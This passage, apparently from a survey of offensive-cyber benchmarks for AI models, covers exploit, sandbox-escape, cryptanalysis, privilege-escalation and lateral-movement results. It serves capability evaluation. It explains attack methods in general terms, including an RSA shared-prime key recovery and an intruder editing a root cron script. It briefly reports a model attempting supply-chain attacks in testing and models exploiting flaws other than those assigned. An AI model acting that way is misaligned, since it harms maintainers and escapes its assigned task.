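| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran both models, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap was widest on kernel flaws. Kernel exploits are hard to write because many processes share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout hard to predict, and because a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. Some kernel flaws also depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control.

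The best model exploited only 17% of the flaws, but the highest possible score is unknown because many tasks have no reference exploit and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. All the models together exploited 239 flaws, including those exploited in longer, six-hour runs.

GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but in 90 cases it used a different flaw from the one assigned. Models most often did this after noticing a more useful flaw near the assigned one. The benchmark did not count these exploits because it tests particular vulnerabilities, but they would still be useful to a real attacker.

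OpenAI later reported success rates of 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, without production safeguards. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, Astra exploited about 381 flaws, more than the 239 exploited across all earlier runs. OpenAI ran these tests itself and may have used a different time limit, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, all in V8, but it keeps the standard protections on and records how far a model gets. Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. They gave each model 300 turns per run and the patch for the flaw, which reveals much about what was wrong. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

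| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the V8 sandbox | Reached outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The public models could often turn a flaw into some control inside the sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. A larger budget would probably not have helped much, because failed runs stopped at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. A different harness helped only slightly. In OpenAI's own Codex, GPT-5.5 exploited one of the 41 flaws to run its own code.

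The weaker models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, where a mistake tends to cause a crash. Flaws in V8's compiler usually make it produce wrong code without crashing, and the public models did not gain control by exploiting them. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds. Models had similar trouble with blind SQL injection, where the site gives no direct sign that the attack is working.

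Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that surprised Lee, who has long experience of V8. It worked almost every time, while public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same technique but dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on it, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204, so all 123 cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. By comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

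By September 2026, ExploitBench was saturated, with OpenAI's scores at 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket, that these scores combine everything a model demonstrated in five attempts per flaw. They therefore can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it remembered.

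OpenAI built its set of recent vulnerabilities because of the same concern about memorization. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the set as 20 severe V8 flaws and the score as the rate at which a model ran its own code. Since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number, the figure must be an average over repeated attempts.

That makes Astra's drop from 100% less dramatic than it looks. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, five attempts at each would exploit about 92% of them, though the share would be lower if some flaws were much harder than others. Sol's drop is harder to explain this way, because a 5.5% average could produce at most about 25% over five attempts. Either Sol relied heavily on memorization, or the recent flaws are harder, or much of its 78.5% came from the earlier stages of an exploit. Astra also found two zero-days during the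 test and used them in its attack, which memorization can't explain.

### Real systems without a planted flaw

ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model the location of the flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the model a real system, such as a phone, a database or an image library, and an objective, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no flaws and suggests no route. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, but others require a zero-day. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it, using factors such as the strength of the protections and how many people have already searched the code for flaws.

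In September, Irregular reported that Astra had solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34. By difficulty, the success rates were:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict Sol's results below the Elite level, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the exact position of the boundary is unreliable. The Elite result also rests on only seven challenges, according to Gooding. If those had been no harder than the Hard ones, Sol would still have had about a 27% chance of failing all seven, so its score of zero doesn't show that they were harder. Astra would have had only about a 3% chance, which suggests that the Elite challenges are harder for it.

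Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database, which let it run commands on the server. It also took over the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would ordinarily need a second exploit to escape. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, by contrast, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine when someone opened a web page. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from ordinary user access to full administrative rights. The experts supervised and checked the work but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

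Gooding reports that in these runs Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working on parts of the problem. The first browser exploit took 29 hours. The investigators then found that the test version lacked some of the released product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. The operating-system exploit took less than 12 hours. The two sets of results are compatible if Astra can exploit hardened targets only with this much time and support. OpenAI has withheld the names of the products, so the results may also differ because the targets were different.

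### Booz Allen's planted and real flaws

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, tests whether models can find flaws in binaries without source code. Booz Allen ran 18 models on a small program with a planted flaw and a large library in real use with a subtle, genuine flaw. The models controlled a machine one command at a time, without a special harness. The results give each model a vulnerability research score, which makes up half of the company's "Cyber Weapon Index". The other half measures how far a model gets through a network intrusion.

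The report says that all kinds of models scored "near ceiling" on the planted flaw, but that "every one of nine frontier API models scored zero" on the real one. It also says that Anthropic's leading models identified the real flaw and that only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The nine models may not have included Anthropic's, but the report doesn't say so. The claim about the planted flaw is also doubtful, because eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability research score of 0, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect performance on half of the test.

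Claude Mythos scored highest at 74, followed by Grok-4.5 at 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 39. Booz Allen did not test Astra. Both the text and the scores show that the real flaw was much harder than the planted one and that an Anthropic model did best. With only one flaw of each kind, the test provides very little evidence for anything beyond that. Some zeros may also be refusals, since one OpenAI model refused part of the intrusion test when told to avoid detection.

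Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells cyber and AI services to American defence and security agencies, and in the report it recommends that the United States invest in AI for both attack and defence. This gives readers a reason to want the scores broken down by flaw and by run before relying on them.

### Has binary work kept pace with coding?

Lee and Brumley ask whether the rapid progress on SWE-bench extends to exploitation. In May 2026 it mostly did not for public models, because models that were already good at programming could not escape the V8 sandbox. The two OpenAI models from later that year allow a more recent comparison. The last column again shows the share of the older model's failures that the newer one eliminated.

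| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Works out the logic of a binary | 55.9% | 88.0% | 73% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploits known V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 35% |
| FrontierCyber | Reaches an objective on a real system | 15% | 38% | 27% |
| ExploitGym | Exploits known flaws in many programs | 30.3% | 42.4% | 17% |

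On coding tests, the same change of model removed 33% of failures on Terminal-Bench and 5% on DeepSWE. By this measure, reverse engineering improved much faster than coding, and exploitation improved about as fast as coding. The ExploitGym figure probably understates the improvement in exploitation, since some of the flaws are impossible to exploit and no model can remove those failures. Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench tasks when given four attempts at each, so that test can measure little further improvement.

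Two models with similar software engineering ability may differ greatly in reverse engineering. In OpenAI's published scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 nearly matches Astra on DeepSWE (73.7% against 74.1%) and is not far behind on Terminal-Bench, but it scored 12.5% on SRE-Bench, about a seventh of Astra's score. Refusals or an unsuitable harness might explain some of that gap, and the figures come from Anthropic's competitor.

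### Where the remaining difficulty lies

When the strongest models know the flaw, writing the exploit no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Astra reached the top of ExploitBench and solved all of Irregular's self-contained exploitation tasks. It still failed most attempts on the recent V8 flaws, so it is less reliable than those scores suggest.

Layered protections were the main obstacle in spring 2026. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws and escaped it on two. On ExploitGym, turning on the protections eliminated 71% of Mythos Preview's successes and 83% of GPT-5.5's. Some of that loss was chance, because each model had only one new attempt per task. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs even on the ExploitBench flaws it could fully exploit, so it might have failed about a third of the ExploitGym tasks it had solved if it had repeated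 them without protections.

More time helps strong models with this kind of problem. In the six-hour ExploitGym runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Astra's extra 12 hours on the released browser fit the same pattern. Against the best models, an additional protection seems to make an attack take more effort more often than it stops the attack.

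Poor judgement about which code is dangerous is harder to measure and probably explains more of the remaining gap. In ExploitGym, some models gave up early because they decided a flaw was unexploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, which averaged 67 minutes. In Booz Allen's test, one leading model correctly analysed the vulnerable part of the large library but then dismissed it as safe. It never tried to write an exploit, so more skill at writing them would not have helped.

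Astra can sometimes make this judgement without source code. On an up-to-date phone in FrontierCyber, it reverse-engineered several system components and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. That flaw involved permissions rather than memory corruption. Evidence on subtle memory flaws in large binaries comes mostly from Booz Allen's single example, so the size of any lag there is unknown.

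## Cryptographic attacks and mathematical reasoning

An intruder who copies Calder Freight's customer database may find it encrypted. Breaking encryption takes mathematics as well as code, so better coding alone might improve this subskill less than it improves auditing or reverse engineering.

### Three kinds of cryptographic attack

Some attacks exploit the *misuse of sound cryptography*, in which a programmer breaks the rules for using a strong algorithm, for example by reusing a random value that should be new for each message. Textbooks describe most of these mistakes, so the attacker mainly has to recognise one.

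A *weak home-made scheme* is a cipher that a programmer invented or altered. No textbook covers that exact scheme, so the attacker has to work out its weakness, which often resembles a known one.

*New cryptanalysis* means finding an unpublished attack on an algorithm that experts have designed and studied, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is used almost everywhere. A practical attack of this kind would be the most serious because it would affect every system that relies on the algorithm.

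Most cryptography tests contain only misused algorithms and home-made schemes. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 CTF challenges from New York University's annual competition, including 52 in cryptography, the largest category. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes another 150 cryptography challenges from several competitions. In both sets, the challenge designers made sure there was a weakness to find in each one.

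A test can also involve cryptography without requiring cryptanalysis. In *CREBench* (2026), a model has to recover a key from a compiled program, but the program uses one of 48 standard ciphers and contains the key, so the task is mostly reverse engineering. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests new cryptanalysis, using algorithms that experts submitted to standards competitions.

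### An example with RSA

RSA is a common method of encrypting and signing data. Each public key contains a large number, the *modulus*, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who learns the primes can calculate the private key.

Suppose two of Calder's servers have the moduli 143 and 221. Real moduli have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-made one on today's computers. But Calder's faulty random number generator has given both servers one prime in common. The greatest common divisor of the two moduli reveals it, and repeated subtraction is enough to find that divisor:

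221 − 143 = 78
143 − 78 = 65
78 − 65 = 13
65 = 5 × 13

The shared prime is 13, so 143 = 11 × 13 and 221 = 13 × 17. To get the private key for 143, the intruder first calculates (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120. If the server's public exponent is 7, its private exponent is the number whose product with 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 120. That number is 103, because 7 × 103 = 721 = 6 × 120 + 1.

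This attack requires mathematical insight because neither modulus looks weak by itself. The attacker has to think of comparing them and know that a common factor would expose both. The coding is trivial, since Python has a built-in function for the greatest common divisor.

Models without tools can fail at the arithmetic even when they know the method. On one of AICrypto's multiple-choice questions about RSA, GPT-4.1 set out the right steps but calculated 44² mod 187 as 65 instead of 66, so it chose the wrong answer. A model that can run code avoids this kind of error, but the code for harder attacks can take hours to write and run.

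### Competition challenges up to mid-2025

The models of 2024 mostly failed Cybench's cryptography tasks. One task, which is close to the Calder example, uses RSA with some digits of both primes leaked. Eight models averaged 8% on it, even with partial credit, according to data from Zhang and colleagues.

Models also scored low on the cryptography tasks in NYU CTF Bench. *CTFusion* (2026) reports average success rates of 10% for cryptography, 11% for binary exploitation and 18% for both web attacks and reverse engineering. These averages cover several combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 16% of the cryptography tasks with one of the harnesses. As with Cybench, the categories may differ in difficulty.

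AICrypto is more informative because it includes human results and tests cryptographic knowledge in three ways. Wang and colleagues ran 17 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, giving each model three attempts at each CTF, with up to 100 actions per attempt.

| Part of AICrypto | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 135 multiple-choice questions | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% |
| 30 proofs | 85.4% of marks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% of marks |
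| 150 CTFs | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% |

The CTF baseline is demanding because it averages the ten best participants in each competition, and it covers only 100 of the challenges. The multiple-choice figure is for the best of three doctoral students, who had a textbook and up to 12 hours.

These models came much closer to the experts on proofs than on CTFs, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood the mathematics and couldn't apply it. The scoring exaggerates the difference because incomplete proofs earn partial credit and incomplete CTFs don't. The proofs also had flaws. On one problem, 15 of the 17 models built a correct encryption scheme, but none fully proved that it was secure.

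On the CTFs, models did well with familiar weaknesses but worse with problems that needed more advanced mathematics, such as those involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). They also tended to apply known attacks without checking that they fitted the problem. For example, o4-mini tried a method that works only when a secret number has few ones in binary, without checking whether it did.

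Published solutions probably didn't inflate the scores much. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the 85 challenges with official solutions online and 68% of the other 65, although the challenges with published solutions may have been harder.

### Did reasoning models make the difference?

Cryptography scores on AICrypto did not jump when OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, in late 2024. They should have if mathematical reasoning had been the main obstacle. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, solved 38 of the 150 CTFs, and GPT-4.1, a later model without extended reasoning, solved 36. The big improvement came with the reasoning models of spring 2025, when o3 solved 74 at its default setting.

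Giving the same model more reasoning had mixed results. A higher effort setting raised o4-mini from 51 solved challenges to 69, and o3 from 74 to 81. Extended reasoning barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's total, which went from 47 to 45. But the Claude models had only 4,000 tokens for reasoning, which is very little for a hard attack.

The next jump came in the second half of 2025. On Irregular's hard private challenges, the best models scored near zero until the middle of the year and roughly 60% by late autumn. Some of these challenges require a model to reason through an unfamiliar cryptographic design, so the best models could apparently break weak home-made schemes by then. The score also covers other skills, such as reverse engineering, and Irregular attributes the rise to better harnesses and training data as well as better reasoning.

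AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also gives no separate score for cryptography, and only eight of the 70 tasks in its comparison are at expert level.

### Attacking schemes that experts designed

CryptanalysisBench contains 191 algorithms, mostly entries to competitions run by NIST, the American standards agency. Researchers had already found practical attacks on 49 of them. For nearly all the other 142, Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack. A model gets an algorithm's source code and two hours to write an attack script, which must succeed against fresh secret keys. Where a random guess would be right half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries.

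Because many of the 142 algorithms may have no practical weakness, the benchmark also includes three weakened versions of each, such as ones with a shorter key or fewer rounds of scrambling. The table counts an attack as successful if the model succeeded in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Already broken (of 49) | Not broken before: success on any version (of 142) | Not broken before: success at full strength |
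|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

The researchers could test Mythos 5 because three of the eight work at Anthropic. Safeguards blocked the tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so the table may not show what the strongest models of July 2026 could do.

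Older Claude models did far worse on the 49 broken schemes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke nine, and Opus 4.6, released about five months later, broke 30. This rise happened at roughly the same time as the one in Irregular's results, and every task here is cryptographic.

Most successful attacks on the 49 schemes exploited the design, but about 22% used only a bug in the accompanying code. On the easier tasks, the most common design weakness was that two different messages could have the same authentication tag, the value that shows nobody has altered a message. An attacker can use this flaw to forge a message without learning the key.

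Training data may have helped the models, because the attacks on these schemes are public. Fluri and colleagues therefore examined AIMer, a signature scheme. Researchers published an attack on it in May 2026, later than any training cutoff disclosed for the tested models. The attack works when someone uses one secret key with many different public settings, and it gets harder with fewer settings. Four of six models recovered the key in at least one version of the task, two of them with only 25 settings. None succeeded with 15 or 11, and none found the May 2026 paper's main method, which works with as few as 11.

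### New results in 2026, and how well they are checked

In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* still stated that language models could find flaws in cryptographic code but could not attack the algorithms themselves. It cited evidence that models can't simulate the internal steps of a hash function. This is weak evidence that they can't do cryptanalysis, because a model with a computer can run the function instead of simulating it.

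By July, models had attacked several algorithms in ways that seem to be new. The five models in CryptanalysisBench broke 14 of the schemes in the second group at full strength, but ten of those attacks relied on bugs in the supplied code, two on gaps in the written specification, and only two on design flaws, in SpoC and KINDI.

SpoC encrypts messages on small devices. One version skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, which leaks enough information for an attacker to recover the whole key after two requests. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack independently. KINDI's designers had published a proof that their scheme didn't need a common safeguard, but Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in it.

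*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview's work on harder targets, including HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as protection against future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. In about 60 hours, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that reduced the expected number of operations needed to break a small version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. To restore the original level of security, HAWK's designers would have to double its key size, which would remove much of its appeal.

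The model's other main target was AES-128, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds, and Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the system to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so it is not a practical threat.

| Target | Result | How far others can check it |
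|---|---|---|
| SpoC and KINDI, full strength | Key recovery | Scripts worked against fresh keys |
| HAWK, small version | Far cheaper key recovery | Public code runs in a few hours |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Key recovery in under an hour | Anthropic says it runs, but had not published it in July |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Practical key recovery | Anthropic had not published it in July |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Faster attack on paper | Too slow to run; experts must check the analysis |

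A cryptography researcher's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), calls the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES result a small step. It also questions how real the AES speedup is, since nobody can run the attack. Anthropic's own account supports some caution. The model found its improved AES attack in about a week, but two researchers who are not cryptography experts needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

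Both projects cost about $100,000 in computation, and people kept the model working. Its early responses ruled out any improvement on the existing AES attacks, and it looked for easier targets. On HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before another copy made it work. Models also gave up early on some exploitable flaws in ExploitGym, so the problem isn't specific to mathematics.

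### Does cryptography follow coding or mathematics?

Mathematical ability rose very fast over the same period. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems from Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but that explains at most a small part of the rise. Coding also improved quickly in those months, so timing alone can't show whether cryptographic ability follows mathematics or coding.

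Neither AICrypto nor CryptanalysisBench varies mathematical and coding ability separately. The closest evidence comes from Fluri and colleagues, who read the records of failed attempts. On most of the 49 schemes that a model failed to break, the model found the right weakness and often named the right attack, but ran out of time before it had working code. Sonnet 4.5, for example, worked out the hidden structure of one scheme and then submitted a placeholder instead of an attack.

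The researchers also gave models the published paper describing the attack. This helped only unevenly, which suggests that missing ideas were not the main obstacle. When the paper helped, it was mainly by pointing models to an attack they could finish. In one case, it led a model away from a much more efficient attack that the model had found by itself.

Extra time helped more. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes, up from 42. It also succeeded on 57 more tasks in the harder group, and it had already found the weakness in about 49 of those during the shorter run.

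This suggests that coding and persistence were the main limits on models' ability to exploit known weaknesses. However, implementing these attacks also involves some mathematics. Models often used a general-purpose solver that never finished, while Mythos 5 succeeded on several schemes by writing a calculation suited to the problem's structure. Understanding an attack well enough to adapt it is also harder than knowing its name.

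One comparison suggests that cryptanalysis ability rises with general hacking ability, though a single pair of models can't establish a rule. The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. Of the 49 broken schemes, GLM-5.2 broke 32 and Opus 4.6 broke 30.

The models of 2026 show no clear lag behind their coding ability on cryptographic misuse or schemes with known weaknesses, though nobody has compared them on coding tasks of matched difficulty. A lag is clearer in new cryptanalysis when known tools aren't enough. The HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and succeeded by applying known tools more thoroughly than people had. The hardest versions of AIMer needed a method that none of the models devised, and better coding would probably not have supplied it.

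## Privilege escalation and movement between machines

An intruder who can log in as an administrator usually does not need to break encryption, because the system decrypts the data for them. Gaining that access usually requires escalating privileges on one machine and moving laterally to others. Both depend more on knowing how people configure systems than on writing programs.

### How an intruder gains rights and moves

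At Calder Freight, the intruder has an account with few rights on the web server. The intruder first lists the commands the account may run, the files it may read or change, and the tasks the server runs on a schedule. The intruder must then notice a misconfiguration, such as a nightly clean-up task that runs with administrative rights and uses a script any user can edit. The intruder can add a line to that script and wait for the task to run. Writing the line is easy. Most of the difficulty lies in noticing the misconfiguration, because the list may have hundreds of entries and nearly all of them are normal.

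To reach other machines, the intruder collects credentials from settings files, scripts and saved logins, works out which systems might accept them and tries them there. After each successful login, the intruder can search that machine too. Calder's backup server, for instance, is more useful to an intruder than the print server because it must be able to log in to every machine it copies.

Most large companies use Microsoft's Active Directory to decide who may log in to which machine. It manages accounts and machines in groups called *domains*, and anyone with administrative rights over a domain controls the whole group. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) therefore calls domain compromise the highest-impact outcome of an internal penetration test. Attackers typically take over a domain in several hops, according to *A Survey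 of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026).

### Small models on twelve Linux machines

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested escalation on a single machine. It focused mainly on models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, because penetration testers may not want to send details of a client's weaknesses to an outside provider. Each of 12 virtual Linux machines had one planted weakness, such as a reused password or a scheduled task that an ordinary user could alter. A model started with an ordinary account and had 40 rounds to become *root*, the Linux administrator. A machine counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three runs, so the scores overstate reliability.

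The researchers varied two kinds of help: a hint naming the part of the system to examine, and five techniques built into the harness, such as supplying reference material and having the model analyse each command's output before choosing the next.

| Model | No help | Hint only | Techniques only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
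| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | Not reported | Not reported |

Without help, the small models solved only one case each. In earlier work on the same machines, Llama 3 8B scored 0% without hints and 17% with them, while a human penetration tester scored 75% and 91%.

Probst and colleagues conclude that finding weaknesses limits the models more than exploiting them. The table supports this for models that had the techniques. With them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each solved two cases without a hint and eight with one, so each missed 75% of the weaknesses it could exploit when told where to look. Without the techniques, exploitation also limited both models. Hints helped Llama solve only one more case and Qwen none, because the models lacked the knowledge to act on them.

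Models sometimes missed a vulnerability because they never looked in the right place. Without hints, none of them solved the three cases in which an intruder could become root through a settings file, a command history or a login key. In other cases, the vulnerable program appeared in a model's own command output, but the model kept trying harmless ones. Hints could also mislead the models, as when one mentioned a periodic backup script and they searched for a file named "backup".

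These models date from 2024, and small models can do better. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters, about half the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that scored 93.3% on 12 Linux scenarios kept out of its training. The model first learned from records of escalation in automatically generated environments, then by trial and error with a reward for success. Trial and error works well here because a program can easily check whether a model has become root, much as unit tests check code.

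### Booz Allen's test on a live network

Booz Allen tested movement across a network as well as privilege escalation. In the intrusion half of its Cyber Weapon Index, 18 models attacked a live, defended Active Directory network. Booz Allen ran each model more than once with a login supplied and more than once from outside without one.

Models earn points for progress through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the domain. Booz Allen checked each claim against network traffic, security logs, intrusion sensors and the record of the model's commands. These checks matter because models can mistake a failed login for a successful one, as ARTEMIS did on the university network.

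| Furthest stage reached | Models, with intrusion scores |
|---|---|
| Domain control | Claude Mythos 86, Muse Spark 1.1 56, Grok-4.5 55, GLM-5.2 47 |
| Lateral movement | GPT-5.6 Sol 53, GPT-5.5-Cyber 45, Kimi K3 38, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 34 |
| Privilege escalation | None |
| Credential access | Claude Opus 4.8 50, Qwen3.5-397B 34 |
| Lasting foothold | Nemotron-Ultra 36 |
| First access | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 34, MiniMax-M3 31, Nemotron-Super 31, Claude Sonnet 5 27, GLM-4.5-Air 22, Qwen3.6-35B 19 |
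| No access | Qwen3-Coder 9 |

Seventeen of the 18 models gained access, and four took control of the domain. The table combines attempts with a supplied login and attempts from outside without credentials, which makes the models look more capable than they were. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion from outside without credentials, so the other three models that took control of the domain must have needed the login. Yet about two-thirds of the models reliably gained first access from outside, and for most of them the main difficulty came afterward.

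Models that reach a later stage don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GLM-5.2 although it never got past credential access, and DeepSeek's two models tied at 34 although one got much further. This is probably because the stage comes from a model's best run, while the score reflects all its runs. Mythos took control in every attempt that began with a login. If that earned full marks and the two conditions count equally, its attempts from outside averaged 72 out of 100, so it probably fell short in some of them.

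Booz Allen doesn't state how many times it repeated each condition, so GLM-5.2's success could have been routine or a single lucky run. It also doesn't state how many points each stage earned or how much computation a model could use. All the results come from one network, and adding a special harness made a large difference in Booz Allen's other runs.

The empty row for privilege escalation also doesn't mean that escalation was easy, because a model can skip that stage. For example, a stolen password may let an intruder log in to a second machine without gaining more rights on the first. The test therefore measures progress through a network better than it measures escalation.

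### Passwords that lead to the next machine

The network track of AgentCyberRange shows more clearly what goes wrong when models move between machines, though it doesn't include attacks on Windows domains. Over three runs without hints, GPT-5.5 completed 43.9% of the tasks at least once. In one range, it took over a reporting server and found an administrator's password in a database there. It used the password to get into a website on a second network, where it gained root access with a reused key. It then reached a third network and took over a machine there, but it never found the credentials for the next service and got no further.

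No system completed another attack path, which began at a company wiki. Liu and colleagues expected an attacker to take over the wiki's server, search the wiki for a password to the company's code repository, and use the code there to find a flaw in another application. The systems took over the server but did not search the wiki systematically, so they never discovered the rest of the path. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, failed in the same way.

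The small Linux models had a similar weakness and often didn't look for passwords in files. GPT-5.5 is far more capable and can clearly use a credential once it has one, but it still didn't consistently search captured machines for information about other machines.

### What coding practice leaves out

Most of the knowledge this work requires belongs to system administration, such as where programs keep their passwords, what a backup account can reach, and which settings are normal. Software engineering covers some of it, and command-line tests like Terminal-Bench come closest to measuring it. Specialising in code is apparently not enough. Qwen3-Coder, built for programming, was the only model tested that never got into Booz Allen's network, though it is also one of the older ones.

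A larger difference is that a model inside a network sees only what its current account can access, and its own actions change the situation. A model fixing a bug can usually read the entire repository, undo a bad change and run the tests again. During an intrusion, a new password can make a failed approach worth retrying, while several wrong guesses may lock an account. Some machines in AgentCyberRange restart periodically, so a model loses its access unless it has prepared a way to get back in.

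Keeping track of all this is a separate skill. In the Linux study, Llama 3.1 8B with hints rose from 17% to 50% when the harness added only a step for analysing each output. It also reached 50% when the harness instead kept the full list of past commands but only the latest output. Both changes helped the model use what it had already found, without giving it new knowledge about Linux.

The size of any lag is unknown without coding tasks of matched difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored at or near the maximum on Irregular's self-contained network attack tasks, which leaves little room for a lag on short tasks. But Sol stopped at lateral movement in Booz Allen's network. The difference suggests that any lag lies more in connecting the steps of an attack than in performing each one, although some models have since completed whole cyber ranges.

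### The attacker's skill and the target's design

Some networks may be hard to cross no matter how skilled the intruder is. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help a ransomware gang of about ten people attack a small or medium-sized company. The experts gave estimates for each step of the attack, discussed them and then estimated again.

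Estimates for lateral movement varied widely. Some estimators doubted that a model would improve on what skilled people already do. Others pointed out that the hardest Cybench tasks take people hours of trial and error, and that a model able to automate such work could help a great deal. But trial and error might alert the defenders.

Some experts argued that success at privilege escalation depends mostly on how defenders configure their systems. If only some companies have a usable weakness, AI can't increase that number unless it finds zero-days. Others replied that most small companies are badly configured and that AI could speed up a step that carries a high risk of detection. The first argument has weakened since December 2025 because models have found many zero-days.

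The strongest claims about the target's design came from simulated experts, language models playing roles such as malware analyst. They agreed almost unanimously that a network's architecture limits lateral movement more than the attacker's skill does, especially where the owner has divided the network into isolated parts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among human experts would be. Murray and colleagues had told the simulated experts to assume a 65% success rate without AI, which several of them took as a sign that attackers already used most of the accessible routes. The simulated experts also varied less than the human experts, possibly because their assigned roles didn't produce diverse views.

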